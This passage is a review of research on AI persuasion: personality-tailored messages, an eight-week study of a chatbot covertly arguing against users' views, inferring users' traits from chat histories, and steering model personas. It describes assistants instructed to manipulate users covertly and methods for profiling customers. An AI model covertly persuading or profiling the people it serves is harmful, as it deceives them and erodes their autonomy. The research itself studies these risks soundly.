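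The models received no information about users' Big Five traits, so Hackenburg and colleagues never tested personality matching. In the later studies, besides users' opinions and explanations, the models received their age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how much the issue mattered to them.

There are two reasons to doubt that personality would have done much better. Tailoring can only help if different people respond best to different messages. If one message works best on nearly everybody, the best policy is to send it to everybody, however much the sender knows about them. Hackenburg and colleagues take their results as support for theories on which people differ only a little in this respect. They also tested a prompt for moral reframing, which told the model to connect its position to the listener's core moral values.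 That is close to argument tailoring, and it did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. (They add that AI may be unusually bad at such strategies, for instance because people find it less empathic.)

The 0.43 points measure the effect of giving a model information about the user beforehand. Models in both groups could read what the user typed and respond to her objections, so the comparison doesn't show how much adapting to someone during the conversation adds. This limits what can be learned from it about adaptive assistants.

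### Debates against people

A debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, also from 2025, found a much larger advantage. It is one of the works that Hackenburg and colleagues cite on the power of tailoring. Salvi's team paired 900 people with either a human opponent or GPT-4 for short online debates. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human who didn't have them.

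The 81% figure is high largely because it compares a tailored machine with an untailored human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has over ordinary people without tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues instead compared models that had information about the user with models that had none. In the debates, GPT-4 without personal facts also did better than people, but by a smaller margin that could have been chance, so tailoring's own contribution is quite uncertain. The confidence interval around the 81% runs from 26% to 161%. The figure is also an increase in odds, which can't be compared directly with a shift of a few points on a scale.

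More recent work shows how large AI's general advantage in persuasion can be. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Randomly chosen laypeople moved opinions by 4.7 points, and AI models moved them 8.2 points further. The models also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared for hours and stood to win up to £1,000. A model restricted to the debaters' message length and writing speed only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The model's advantage came from the volume of material it could produce, and it was prompted to give information.

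Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used language models to test customisation and conversation in two preregistered survey experiments (they published their plan of analysis in advance). According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), neither customised messages nor conversations did better than one basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues' larger study contradicts the result on conversation, as they found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. The two teams nearly agree on customisation, and an effect of half a point would be easy to miss in a smaller sample.

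### Sorting out the disagreement

In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz (2026) propose a framework for classifying such studies by the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the tailoring, and how the message reaches people. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) gives some of the options. The information might come from a survey or from a person's digital traces, and might describe demographics, behaviour or psychology. The tailoring might address one trait or several. The message might be text, audio or video, and might be interactive or repeated.

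Under this scheme, the two sides have mostly studied different things. Matz's and Xu's teams used personality scores from questionnaires, addressed one trait at a time and showed people fixed texts. Hackenburg's team tailored live conversations to people's opinions and demographics. Neither result refutes the other. A large experiment that gave a conversational model people's Big Five scores would be more informative than more studies of either kind.

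It seems to matter at least as much whether the tailored message is compared with a generic message or a deliberately unsuitable one, and whether researchers record a rating, an opinion or a payment. Kellogg Insight describes the common theme of the research as individualised messages outperforming generic ones, and most results do point in that direction. But the gains are smaller when the comparison is a competent generic message and people have to do more than rate it. In those cases, the gains were half a point of opinion, a quarter of a cent, or a stated price that rose for a trip to Rome but hardly changed for shoes.

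Most of the research has addressed a single trait, and a model that drew on someone's whole personality might do better. Matz's team tried this with ChatGPT before their last experiment but gave up because it wrote a separate sentence for each trait. Newer models would presumably combine the traits less clumsily. Kellogg Insight also mentions the risk that people will find a message creepy if it fits them too well.

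### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to read a message or discuss a topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could influence people while they used it for their own purposes.

The researchers built a general assistant with web search, voice and a phone version, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of the information it had about them. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the main experiment, which ran from early August to late September 2026. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

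The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and AI. For one group, they used the system prompt to instruct the assistant to argue in passing against the user's view whenever a conversation offered an opening, but at most once per session. Everyone else used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a typical laboratory study.

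Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a result of borderline statistical significance, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The covert campaign would have shifted that vote by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

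After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. Even so, the subject came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Users in the covert group were still slightly more likely than other users to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They trusted it as much as the other users did and sent about as many messages, although they may have kept chatting because they were paid.

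The assistant chose its side according to each user's opinion, but the researchers did not test tailoring, since they did not compare arguments that fitted a user's personality with arguments that didn't. Velez and colleagues mention targeted messages only briefly, and judge from earlier work, including that of Simchon and colleagues, that such messages have similarly modest effects.

### Why laboratory effects may not carry over

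A persuasive message has to reach people before it can work, and laboratory studies guarantee that it does. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues called reaching people a critical bottleneck, because long, fact-heavy conversations worked best and it was unclear how many people would choose to have them. Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues suggest that few do. In the last week of September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. People who raise politics with a chatbot probably care about it more than most and are harder to persuade.

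But rarity can't be the whole explanation. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who never received the argument, the estimated effect on those who did was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Having more persuasive conversations didn't seem to increase the effect either. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would find. The third of users with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but didn't change their minds any more than that group did.

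The covert argument was also much shorter. A typical conversation in which it appeared had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 when the argument was open. If persuasion depends on the amount of information, as Hackenburg's experiments indicate, a passing remark should have little effect.

The delay before measurement probably also explains some of the gap. Participants answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old. In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. At that rate, an effect of 0.36 would fade to about 0.13 or 0.15, still around four times the covert result. Covert persuasion looked stronger, at 0.099, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for it within a day of the final survey. But membership of that group depended on people's own behaviour,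 so the comparison is only suggestive.

The assistant may have been less persuasive than it could have been. It was instructed to avoid suspicion and had not been trained to persuade, and participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A less scrupulous company could raise its subject more often, argue harder or choose biased sources. Velez and colleagues reply that harder persuasion would be easier to detect, both for users and for outside auditors, who can ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and look for a slant. They also chose an unusually favourable topic and paid people to keep talking, which should have made persuasion easier than in real life. They don't call the danger negligible, because even a very small shift could matter in a close election.

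The same project also tested conversations on an assigned topic. During the third week, before the main experiment began, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which in some cases had instructions to be positive about it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The platform was the same as in the covert campaign, the assistant was familiar and the instruction was similar, but the effect was about five times as large.

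In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI models can also affect behaviour, based on two experiments with 17,950 responses from more than 14,700 people. The models were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The lack of openings for persuasion therefore protects people who use a general assistant for recipes and homework much better than it protects customers. The traveller who opens her insurer's chat has already raised the subject of insurance, and the assistant can discuss it for as long as she stays. The open conversation is the closer comparison for her, although buying cover is not much like changing one's mind about basic income. If her personality is about as useful to the insurer as age and party were to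 Hackenburg's models, most of the assistant's influence would come from the conversation itself, and matching its messages to her personality would add only a little.

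## An experiment separating an assistant's style from its arguments

In the political experiments, a model that had information about the user could use it to choose its reasons, its tone or both. The investment study by Rahman and colleagues varied reasons and tone independently. It also directly tested a personality-matched assistant, because half of the participants talked to an assistant that imitated their own Big Five profile while arguing for a recommendation.

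### Three stocks and an arbitrary recommendation

The 240 participants were American adults with some experience of the stock market. They filled in the Mini-IPIP and described their circumstances and values, then ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed. A card for each showed its share price, its main financial figures, a case for buying and a case against. There was no correct answer, and between them the participants chose all six possible rankings.

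Each participant then discussed the stocks for up to ten minutes with an assistant running on GPT-5.4. The software had assigned the assistant one of the six rankings in rotation, regardless of what the participant thought. About 15% of participants already agreed with the assigned ranking, and nearly half had a ranking as far from it as possible. After the conversation, everyone ranked the stocks again and was told that keeping the first ranking was equally acceptable.

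Half the participants got an assistant whose style matched their personality, and the other half got plain statements in a flat tone. Independently of this, half got arguments tailored to their lives, which made four groups of 60.

To match the style, the software converted a participant's questionnaire scores into instructions about the length of replies, punctuation, tone and hedging. For a very extraverted participant, the instructions were to be energetic and talkative and to use exclamation marks and emojis. To tailor the arguments, the software required every reply to connect a point about the stocks to a fact about the participant's life, such as their job or income. None of these facts were personality traits, so the experiment tested personality as a guide to an assistant's style but not to its choice of arguments.

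All four versions of the assistant followed the same six steps, from announcing the ranking, through comparing the stocks in pairs, to a summary. They could use only the figures and arguments on the cards, had to remind participants that the decision was their own, and could not ask them to change their ranking. Every version also had the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, so even the plainest assistant responded to the individual to some extent. Rahman and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts without telling it which condition each came from, and it found that the assistants used about the same amount of the evidence in every condition.

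### Who changed their ranking

The published totals imply these figures for the four groups:

| Share who changed their ranking | Flat style | Matched style |
|---|---|---|
| Untailored arguments | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Tailored arguments | 55.0% | 63.3% |

Averaged over the two styles, these are the 35.0% and 59.2% mentioned earlier. But a person can change her ranking without moving closer to the assistant's, so Rahman and colleagues also added up how many places each stock was from its position in the assistant's ranking. Someone who ranked the stocks B, A, C when the assistant argued for A, B, C had a distance of 2, and the maximum was 4. People moved 1.48 places closer on average with tailored arguments, compared with 0.98 without. The odds of a larger movement towards the assistant were 2.04 times as high with tailored arguments (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

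Matching the style raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 40.8% to 53.3%. On its own, that difference would be barely statistically significant (*p* = .044). But it was one of eight behavioural outcomes, and if they were unrelated, at least one would look significant by chance about a third of the time. After correcting for the number of tests, the *p*-value was .351. Matching the style also didn't bring people closer to the assistant's ranking. They moved an average of 1.22 places closer with the matched style and 1.25 with the flat tone. A matched style may have made people more willing to reorder the stocks, but a deployer with something to sell needs them to move in a particular direction.

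The result for tailored arguments also has a weakness. Before and after the conversation, participants, who had no money at stake, rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each stock. Their ratings shifted towards the assistant's favourite and away from its last choice by a combined 27.6 points with tailored arguments and 27.4 without. Tailoring therefore changed how people ranked the stocks but made almost no difference to how far their ratings moved. This may be because many people rated two stocks almost equally, so a small shift was enough to swap them.

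The experiment also had no group that ranked the stocks twice without talking to an assistant, so some of the 26.7% who changed their minds after the plainest conversation might have done so anyway.

### What 60 people per group can rule out

To estimate the effect of style, Rahman and colleagues compared all 120 people who got a matched style with the 120 who did not. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.37. In the 702 experiments on matched messages, the average benefit of matching was equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35, and this experiment could easily have missed a style effect of that size. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, the researchers would have needed about 390 people in each group.

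A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effect of a matched style on movement towards the assistant between –0.43 and +0.37 places, while tailored arguments added 0.50. Style matching of this kind therefore probably mattered less than tailoring, but could still have had a modest benefit.

The small groups make it even harder to tell whether the two methods reinforce each other, because that requires comparing all four groups. The confidence interval is so wide that a matched style could have cut tailoring's effect on the odds of reconsidering to a quarter or nearly doubled it. An insurer deciding whether to combine a matched style with tailored arguments would learn almost nothing from this result.

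The experiment also compared a subtle change in style with an obvious change in argument. When the assistant adapted its style to participants, their average rating of how similar to their own and how tailored to them the style seemed rose only from 4.72 to 5.23 out of 7. When it tailored its arguments, their average rating of how much the recommendations drew on information about them rose from 3.39 to 5.57.

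The experiment also compared the matched style with a flat tone, not with a personality that clashed with the participant's. If the matched assistants had done better, it might have been because people respond to an assistant with some personality, whether or not it resembles their own. The matched assistants also copied the user, whereas the travel insurer's assistant met an anxious customer with calm reassurance. An assistant that copied her would presumably have sounded anxious itself. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a persona chosen to complement someone's traits.

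### The ratings that did not change

After the conversation, participants rated the quality of the assistant's responses, the correctness of its ranking, its intelligence, its likeability, their trust in its performance and in its morals, and how likely they were to use it again. Neither a matched style nor tailored arguments had a detectable effect on any of these ratings. Trust in the assistant's morals, for example, was 5.05 out of 7 with tailored arguments and 4.98 without. If anything, participants liked the assistant slightly less when it tailored its arguments (4.00 out of 5, compared with 4.19).

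This matters because user ratings are an obvious way to check a new assistant. A company that tested tailored arguments and looked only at satisfaction and trust would have concluded that they had no effect, even though many more of its users were changing their decisions. It also would not have received bad reviews that might lead it to investigate. The participants noticed the tailoring and said that the assistant had influenced them more, but noticing it evidently did not prevent the influence.

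"Unchanged" here means no large change. Rahman and colleagues could rule out differences of 0.4 standard deviations or more for most of the ratings, but not for the effect of tailoring on likeability. They chose that limit after collecting the data. A company with a million users could detect much smaller differences, and might find that tailoring does affect satisfaction a little.

A good financial adviser uses a client's age and income to decide what to recommend. In this experiment, the software assigned the assistant a ranking to recommend, and the assistant then had to connect it to the participant's life. There is reason to be suspicious of these tailored arguments, because the assistant would have cited the same job and household to support the opposite ranking.

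### Why a similar assistant might be more likeable

Matching an assistant's style to its user relies on similarity-attraction, the tendency to respond more warmly to people who resemble oneself. In *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?*, Nass and Lee (2001) tested whether this tendency extends to machines. Extroverts and introverts heard an obviously synthetic voice, either extroverted or introverted, on a website that sold books. Participants recognised the voice's personality. When it was like their own, they gave better evaluations of the voice, the book reviews and the reviewer. A higher opinion of a review could well help to sell a book, but these evaluations don't measure sales.

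Later studies have often found the same. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes work by Braun and colleagues on voice assistants in cars, in which drivers liked and trusted an assistant more if it matched their personality and less if it was mismatched. But *Can Robots Manifest Personality?*, an experiment in which 48 people interacted with Sony's robot dog AIBO, found several opposite effects, with people responding better to a robot unlike themselves. *Vibe Check* cites a similar result from Isbister and Nass for an on-screen character, and a test by Spagnolli and colleagues in which matching a health chatbot to the user brought no significant benefit.

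The main experiment in *Vibe Check* shows how easily one can mistake a generally likeable assistant for a well-matched one. Its 150 participants spent up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Rahman and Desai replaced neuroticism with its opposite, emotional stability, and had the assistant express all five traits weakly for one group, moderately for another and strongly for a third. People rated the moderate assistant above the weak one on all six measures, including trust and likeability, and above the strong one on likeability and intelligence.

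Rahman and Desai also calculated how closely each participant's own profile resembled the assistant's. People liked the assistant more (a correlation of .30) and trusted it more (.29) when it resembled them more closely. But assistants were not assigned by personality, and the moderate assistant was the closest match for most people, so similarity and moderation went together. Once the researchers controlled for which assistant each person had used, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, a borderline result, and had no clear effect on the other five ratings. On this evidence, a company could get most of the benefit by giving everyone the same moderate assistant. The study did not measure whether the assistant influenced anyone's choices.

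### From liking to compliance

A deployer who hopes to profit from similarity-attraction must assume that people who like an assistant more will also follow more of its suggestions. Ruijten (2021), in *The similarity-attraction paradigm in persuasive technology*, tested that assumption by showing people automated persuasive messages in either a dominant or a submissive style. He expected people to be more open to persuasion by the system whose style matched their own personality. Matching improved people's opinion of the system but did not make it more persuasive. The dominant style was more persuasive than the submissive one, although people liked it less.

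The assumption has some support. According to *Vibe Check*, Shumanov and Johnson reported that customers were more engaged and more willing to buy when a customer service chatbot was about as extraverted as they were. But *Evaluation of computer-tailored motivational messaging in a health promotion context* (2019), a randomised trial of a health programme, found that adapting messages to the recipient improved people's attitudes to the messages without necessarily changing their behaviour in the longer term. *Busting the one voice fits all myth* (2023) reports signs that matching can even provoke resistance. Software automatically gave people a voice assistant with a personality like theirs, which then presented misinformation about vaccines. After hearing it, as many as 38% of unvaccinated participants moved towards getting vaccinated.

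The best illustration of how liking and deciding can come apart is an experiment on charity by Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*. They had 360 people chat for three minutes with an assistant raising money for a fictional wildlife charity, then decide how much of a virtual €10 to donate. There were eight personas, combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. The researchers assigned them at random and did not match them to the participants' personalities. Average donations did not differ reliably between the eight. (The test of manner was a weak one, because in a separate check only about a quarter of people recognised the optimistic, submissive personas as submissive.)

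Pessimistic assistants raised slightly more in donations, a difference of only borderline significance, even though they scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 lower on perceived competence. Across individuals, each additional point of trust in the assistant went with €0.97 more in donations, and each point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. If those associations were causal, and nothing else about pessimism mattered, the pessimistic assistants should have raised about €0.55 less per person.

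The donors may have had other reasons to trust the assistant. Someone who cares about wildlife is likely to give generously and also to warm to anyone who asks on behalf of animals. Participants also rated the assistant after deciding how much to donate, and a person who has just given away €8 has some motive to think well of whoever asked for it. Pessimism may have worked differently. It put people in a worse mood, and Rahman and colleagues suggest that they may have given to feel better.

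*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports another experiment, in which personal details and a friendly manner did not make an assistant more persuasive. The 407 British participants read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier, and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover its risks. An assistant then argued that the experts were exaggerating. For some participants, it explained its points through analogies with their job, studies or hobbies. For some, it was warm, praising their questions and adding emojis. The design again had four groups, and the assistant used the same arguments in all of them.

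The plain, neutral assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal analogies made it about 7 points less effective on a 100-point scale, while an assistant with both did about as well as the plain one. These differences in style had no detectable effect on trust or on the decision. Every version was persuasive, with between 54% and 60% of those who had at first approved the budget later rejecting it.

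The two experiments may differ on tailored arguments because they tailored them differently. Knowing that someone enjoys gardening might help an assistant explain a flood barrier to her, but it gives her no reason to reject the budget, whereas income and age affect how a person should invest. Yazan and colleagues also point out that the analogies made the answers about 21 words longer, which may have diluted the arguments. If personal details persuade because they are relevant to the decision, the travel insurer would do better to know where its customer is going than how neurotic she is. No experiment has yet directly compared relevant and irrelevant personal details.

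Yazan and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of trust. In an analysis that adjusted for both, people who trusted the assistant's competence more lost more confidence in the experts, while those who trusted it more on an emotional level lost less. As in the charity experiment, participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so these associations don't show what caused what. Still, they don't fit the idea that a warm relationship makes users obedient. In the investment study, experienced investors trusted the assistant's morals more than less experienced ones did, yet the less experienced seemed to move further towards its ranking.

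Liking may still matter, because people have to like an assistant well enough to keep using it. Nearly all of these experiments involved one short conversation, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a matched style could matter more over weeks of use.

### Adapting to a user's pulse

A personality score stays the same throughout a conversation, but an assistant could also respond to the user's reactions from minute to minute. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 24 people wearing a virtual reality headset with built-in sensors. Each participant had four spoken conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. The researchers told participants about the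 sensing only halfway through the experiment.

Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the sensing data and 2.33 when it did not. Over all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of 46 without (26%). Unlike in most of the other experiments, participants' ratings of the chatbot and its effect on their opinions changed in the same direction.

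The result is striking for such a small study, but the chatbot may not have read anyone's feelings correctly. The conversations with sensing added both the data and instructions to act on them. Wei and colleagues did not include a version that received somebody else's heart rate, which would have shown whether accurate data mattered. About 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question when it had the data, compared with 92% otherwise, so it may have been more persuasive simply because it made more assertions instead of asking questions.

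After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the gap in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear change in how much opinions moved. Disclosure always came before the third conversation, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of fatigue or practice. One participant who knew about the sensing said that during the chat, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

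## Estimating a user's personality and setting the model's

The chatbot in the virtual reality experiment had sensors that showed how its user was reacting, but most deployers have only the text a customer types and perhaps a record of her earlier chats. To adapt to her, their software must estimate her traits from that text and then get the model to express a persona that suits those traits. Language models have made both steps cheap for deployers, but the estimates are still rough, and a model doesn't always take on the personality a deployer sets.

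### From Likes to chat histories

Researchers were inferring private characteristics from online behaviour long before chatbots became popular. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Kosinski and colleagues that did this with Facebook Likes. Peters and Matz later found that language models could predict personality from social media posts about as accurately as models trained specifically for the task, according to *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026).

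Customers asking about a missed connection reveal less about their personality than people talking to a chatbot that is trying to assess it. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), people talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4. When the chatbot tried to assess their personality, its estimates were moderately accurate, and this did not make the conversation less enjoyable. When it acted as an ordinary helpful assistant, its estimates had an average correlation of only .117 with users' traits, ranging from about zero to .209 depending on the trait.

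A purpose-built interview does better. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model interviewed people in a guided chat, and its scores correlated with their results on a 50-item questionnaire at .38 to .58, depending on the trait. Participants rated the chat and the questionnaire as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, even though the two gave significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion. A user's agreement with a profile therefore doesn't confirm that the profile is right.

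Even an interview can fail if it doesn't cover the right topics. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports almost no correlation for some questionnaire items, including whether a person is outgoing (–.02 for one model and –.04 for another). The models also chose the middle of the scale less often than people do and favoured the extremes. Software that did this would give many average customers a persona meant for someone with a more extreme personality.

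The most realistic test used people's own ChatGPT histories. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 users and trained models to sort each user into one of three levels on each trait. The models beat random guessing in several cases but not all. Their accuracy for extraversion was up to 44% higher than the baseline when people were discussing relationships or reflecting on their lives. If the baseline was one in three, the models classified about 48% of users correctly.

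Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the highest accuracy for any trait was 61%. Agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest to predict and conscientiousness was the hardest. Predictions were more accurate with longer chat histories. The study, by Cögendez and colleagues, used RoBERTa, which is small by current standards, so a larger model might predict personality more accurately from the same chats.

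### Facts are easier to infer than traits

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested whether a model could infer facts about users, such as country, gender and age, but did not test personality. They took the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which users described themselves, and had Llama 3.3 70B guess these facts from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when every guess is right. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the evidence for country and gender.

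The model made some serious errors that these averages don't show. It mistook half of the women for men, apparently because it associated technical questions with men, and it did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. A deployer that relied on such guesses would misjudge some groups of customers far more often than others.

Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used simple classifiers to predict demographic facts and personality from Reddit comments. Gender, nationality and age were slightly easier to predict than personality. The average improvement in F1 over always guessing the most common answer was 0.25 for gender, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for the personality measures. Those measures came from the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into types, so the results may not hold for the Big Five.

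Chatbots seem more willing to guess personality than age. Seki and Tahara had 15 people in Japan, all long-term users of paid ChatGPT, ask it to profile them from their past conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to infer the age of five users and the gender of six, but it inferred everyone's personality. For seven users, it did so without listing anything they had said outright about their personality. Users rated 72% of all its inferences 5 or 6 out of 6 for accuracy, but people tend to accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves.

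An assistant with a memory may already store sensitive facts about a user, and its writing can reveal them. Huang and colleagues gave five recent models a set of memories that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes or money trouble, then had them write routine messages about hotels and meals. When told to protect the user's privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the fact. But in 25% of cases, after adjustment for lucky guesses, a second model could identify it within three guesses from at least one of five replies. For example, a request for a fridge and a low-sugar breakfast was enough to identify the fact.

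The travel insurer already knows its customer's age and destination from her policy, so it would have to infer only her personality. Going by the investment experiment, her personality may be less useful to the insurer than those details, even though it is harder to get.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose the insurer has two personas, one for customers above the median in neuroticism and one for those below it. Let *r* be the correlation between its estimates and the customers' true scores, and assume that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. When the software places a customer above the median, the probability that she really is above it is

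P = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A chart shows why. A true score equals *r* times the estimate plus independent noise. With the estimate on one axis and the noise on the other, both in standard units, the customers form a round cloud. One line through its centre separates high estimates from low ones, and another separates high true scores from low ones. The lines cross at an angle of arccos(*r*), forming two wedges of that angle in which the estimate is high and the true score low, or the reverse. The software is wrong about everyone in those wedges. At *r* = 0.4 the angle is 66.4 degrees, so the wedges hold 66.4/180 of the customers, or 37%. The other 63% get the right persona, compared with 50% if a coin toss decided.

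Now suppose that, compared with a neutral persona, the right one wins the insurer two extra sales per 100 customers and the wrong one loses it two. With perfect estimates, the insurer would gain two sales per 100. At *r* = 0.4, the 37 customers with the wrong persona cancel out 37 of the 63 with the right one, leaving the benefit of 26. Only about 26% of the ideal gain survives, or roughly half a sale per 100 customers. The general formula for the surviving share is 2 arcsin(*r*)/π, which gives these results:

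| Source of the estimate | *r* | Users on the correct side of the median | Share of the ideal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant chat, average trait | .117 | 54% | 7% |
| Guided interview, least accurate trait | .38 | 62% | 25% |
| Guided interview, most accurate trait | .58 | 70% | 39% |
| Year-old questionnaire score for neuroticism | .69 | 74% | 48% |

These figures compare the estimates with questionnaire scores as if those scores were exact. Since the scores contain errors too, the estimates are probably somewhat closer to people's real traits than the table implies.

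The result also depends on how much harm a mismatch does. At *r* = 0.4, the insurer would keep 63% of the gain if the wrong persona did no harm. If the wrong persona did more than 1.7 times as much harm as the right one did good, the insurer would do better to use a neutral persona for everyone. Harm that large is a real possibility, since GPT-4.5's charity appeals lost more in ratings from a wrong profile than they gained from a right one, although the wrong profiles there were extreme.

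However, the calculation counts every mistake equally, even though most mistakes involve people close to the median, who may not care much which persona they get. If the effect of a persona grows in proportion to how far a customer is from average, the surviving share is *r*, or 40%. A cautious deployer could also adapt only to customers with extreme estimates. At *r* = 0.4, someone whose estimate is two standard deviations above average has an 81% chance of being above the median, but fewer than one customer in 20 has an estimate that far from average in either direction.

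Matching several traits at once makes at least one error more likely. If *r* were 0.4 for each of the Big Five and the errors were independent, the software would put only about one customer in ten on the correct side of the median for all five.

### Setting a persona with a prompt

The easiest way to give a model a personality is to describe it in the system prompt. To check the result, researchers often have the model fill in a personality questionnaire written for people. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Serapio-García and colleagues found such tests reliable and valid for some models under certain prompts, meaning that the scores were consistent and measured what they were supposed to. A deployer cannot assume that the scores will be reliable or valid for a new model or prompt. A model that describes itself as outgoing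 on the questionnaire may still sound subdued when it explains an insurance policy.

Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, judged prompted personalities from conversation instead. They had GPT-5.2 play a chat partner, or a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop, and either told it to be high in one of the Big Five traits or gave it no personality. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the personality GPT-5.2 expressed. In casual English chat, prompts for openness and neuroticism had a clear effect, while those for conscientiousness and agreeableness had less.

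The model's assigned role sometimes affected its personality ratings more than the personality instruction did. For openness, the role explained 42% of the variation in ratings and the instruction explained 25%. When GPT-5.2 was selling electronics, its prompted personalities seemed similar, except for neuroticism. An insurer that told its sales assistant to be outgoing with one customer and imaginative with another might therefore get rather similar behavior with both. However, the ratings came from a model, and people might notice differences that it missed.

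Prompts can also have unexpected effects. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which began praising Hitler after a change to its system prompt. They add that experienced users can often get around a prompt's instructions.

### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on examples of the desired personality, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Frising and Balcells consider this more reliable across a broad range of inputs than prompting, but it takes data, computing power and time.

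Fine-tuning is also better suited to giving every customer the same persona than to giving each customer a different one. With three levels for each trait, as in the investment study, the Big Five make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a deployer that wanted a fine-tuned version for each would have to train and store 243 versions. It could reduce the number by ignoring some traits, or by fine-tuning one pleasant default and using prompts for the other personas.

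### How a steering vector works

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, without changing its weights. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Steering relies on the hypothesis that some traits correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. For example, moving the activations in one direction would make the text more extraverted, and moving them in the opposite direction would make it less so.

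The usual way to find the direction is to subtract one average from another, as *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) explains. For extraversion, a researcher has the model write many extraverted replies and many introverted ones and records the activations at a chosen layer for both sets. The steering vector is

*v* = (average for high-trait text) – (average for low-trait text)

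While the model is writing for a user, the software replaces the activations *h* at that layer with

*h′* = *h* + λ*v*

where λ sets the strength. A positive λ adds extraversion, a negative one reduces it, and zero leaves the model as it was.

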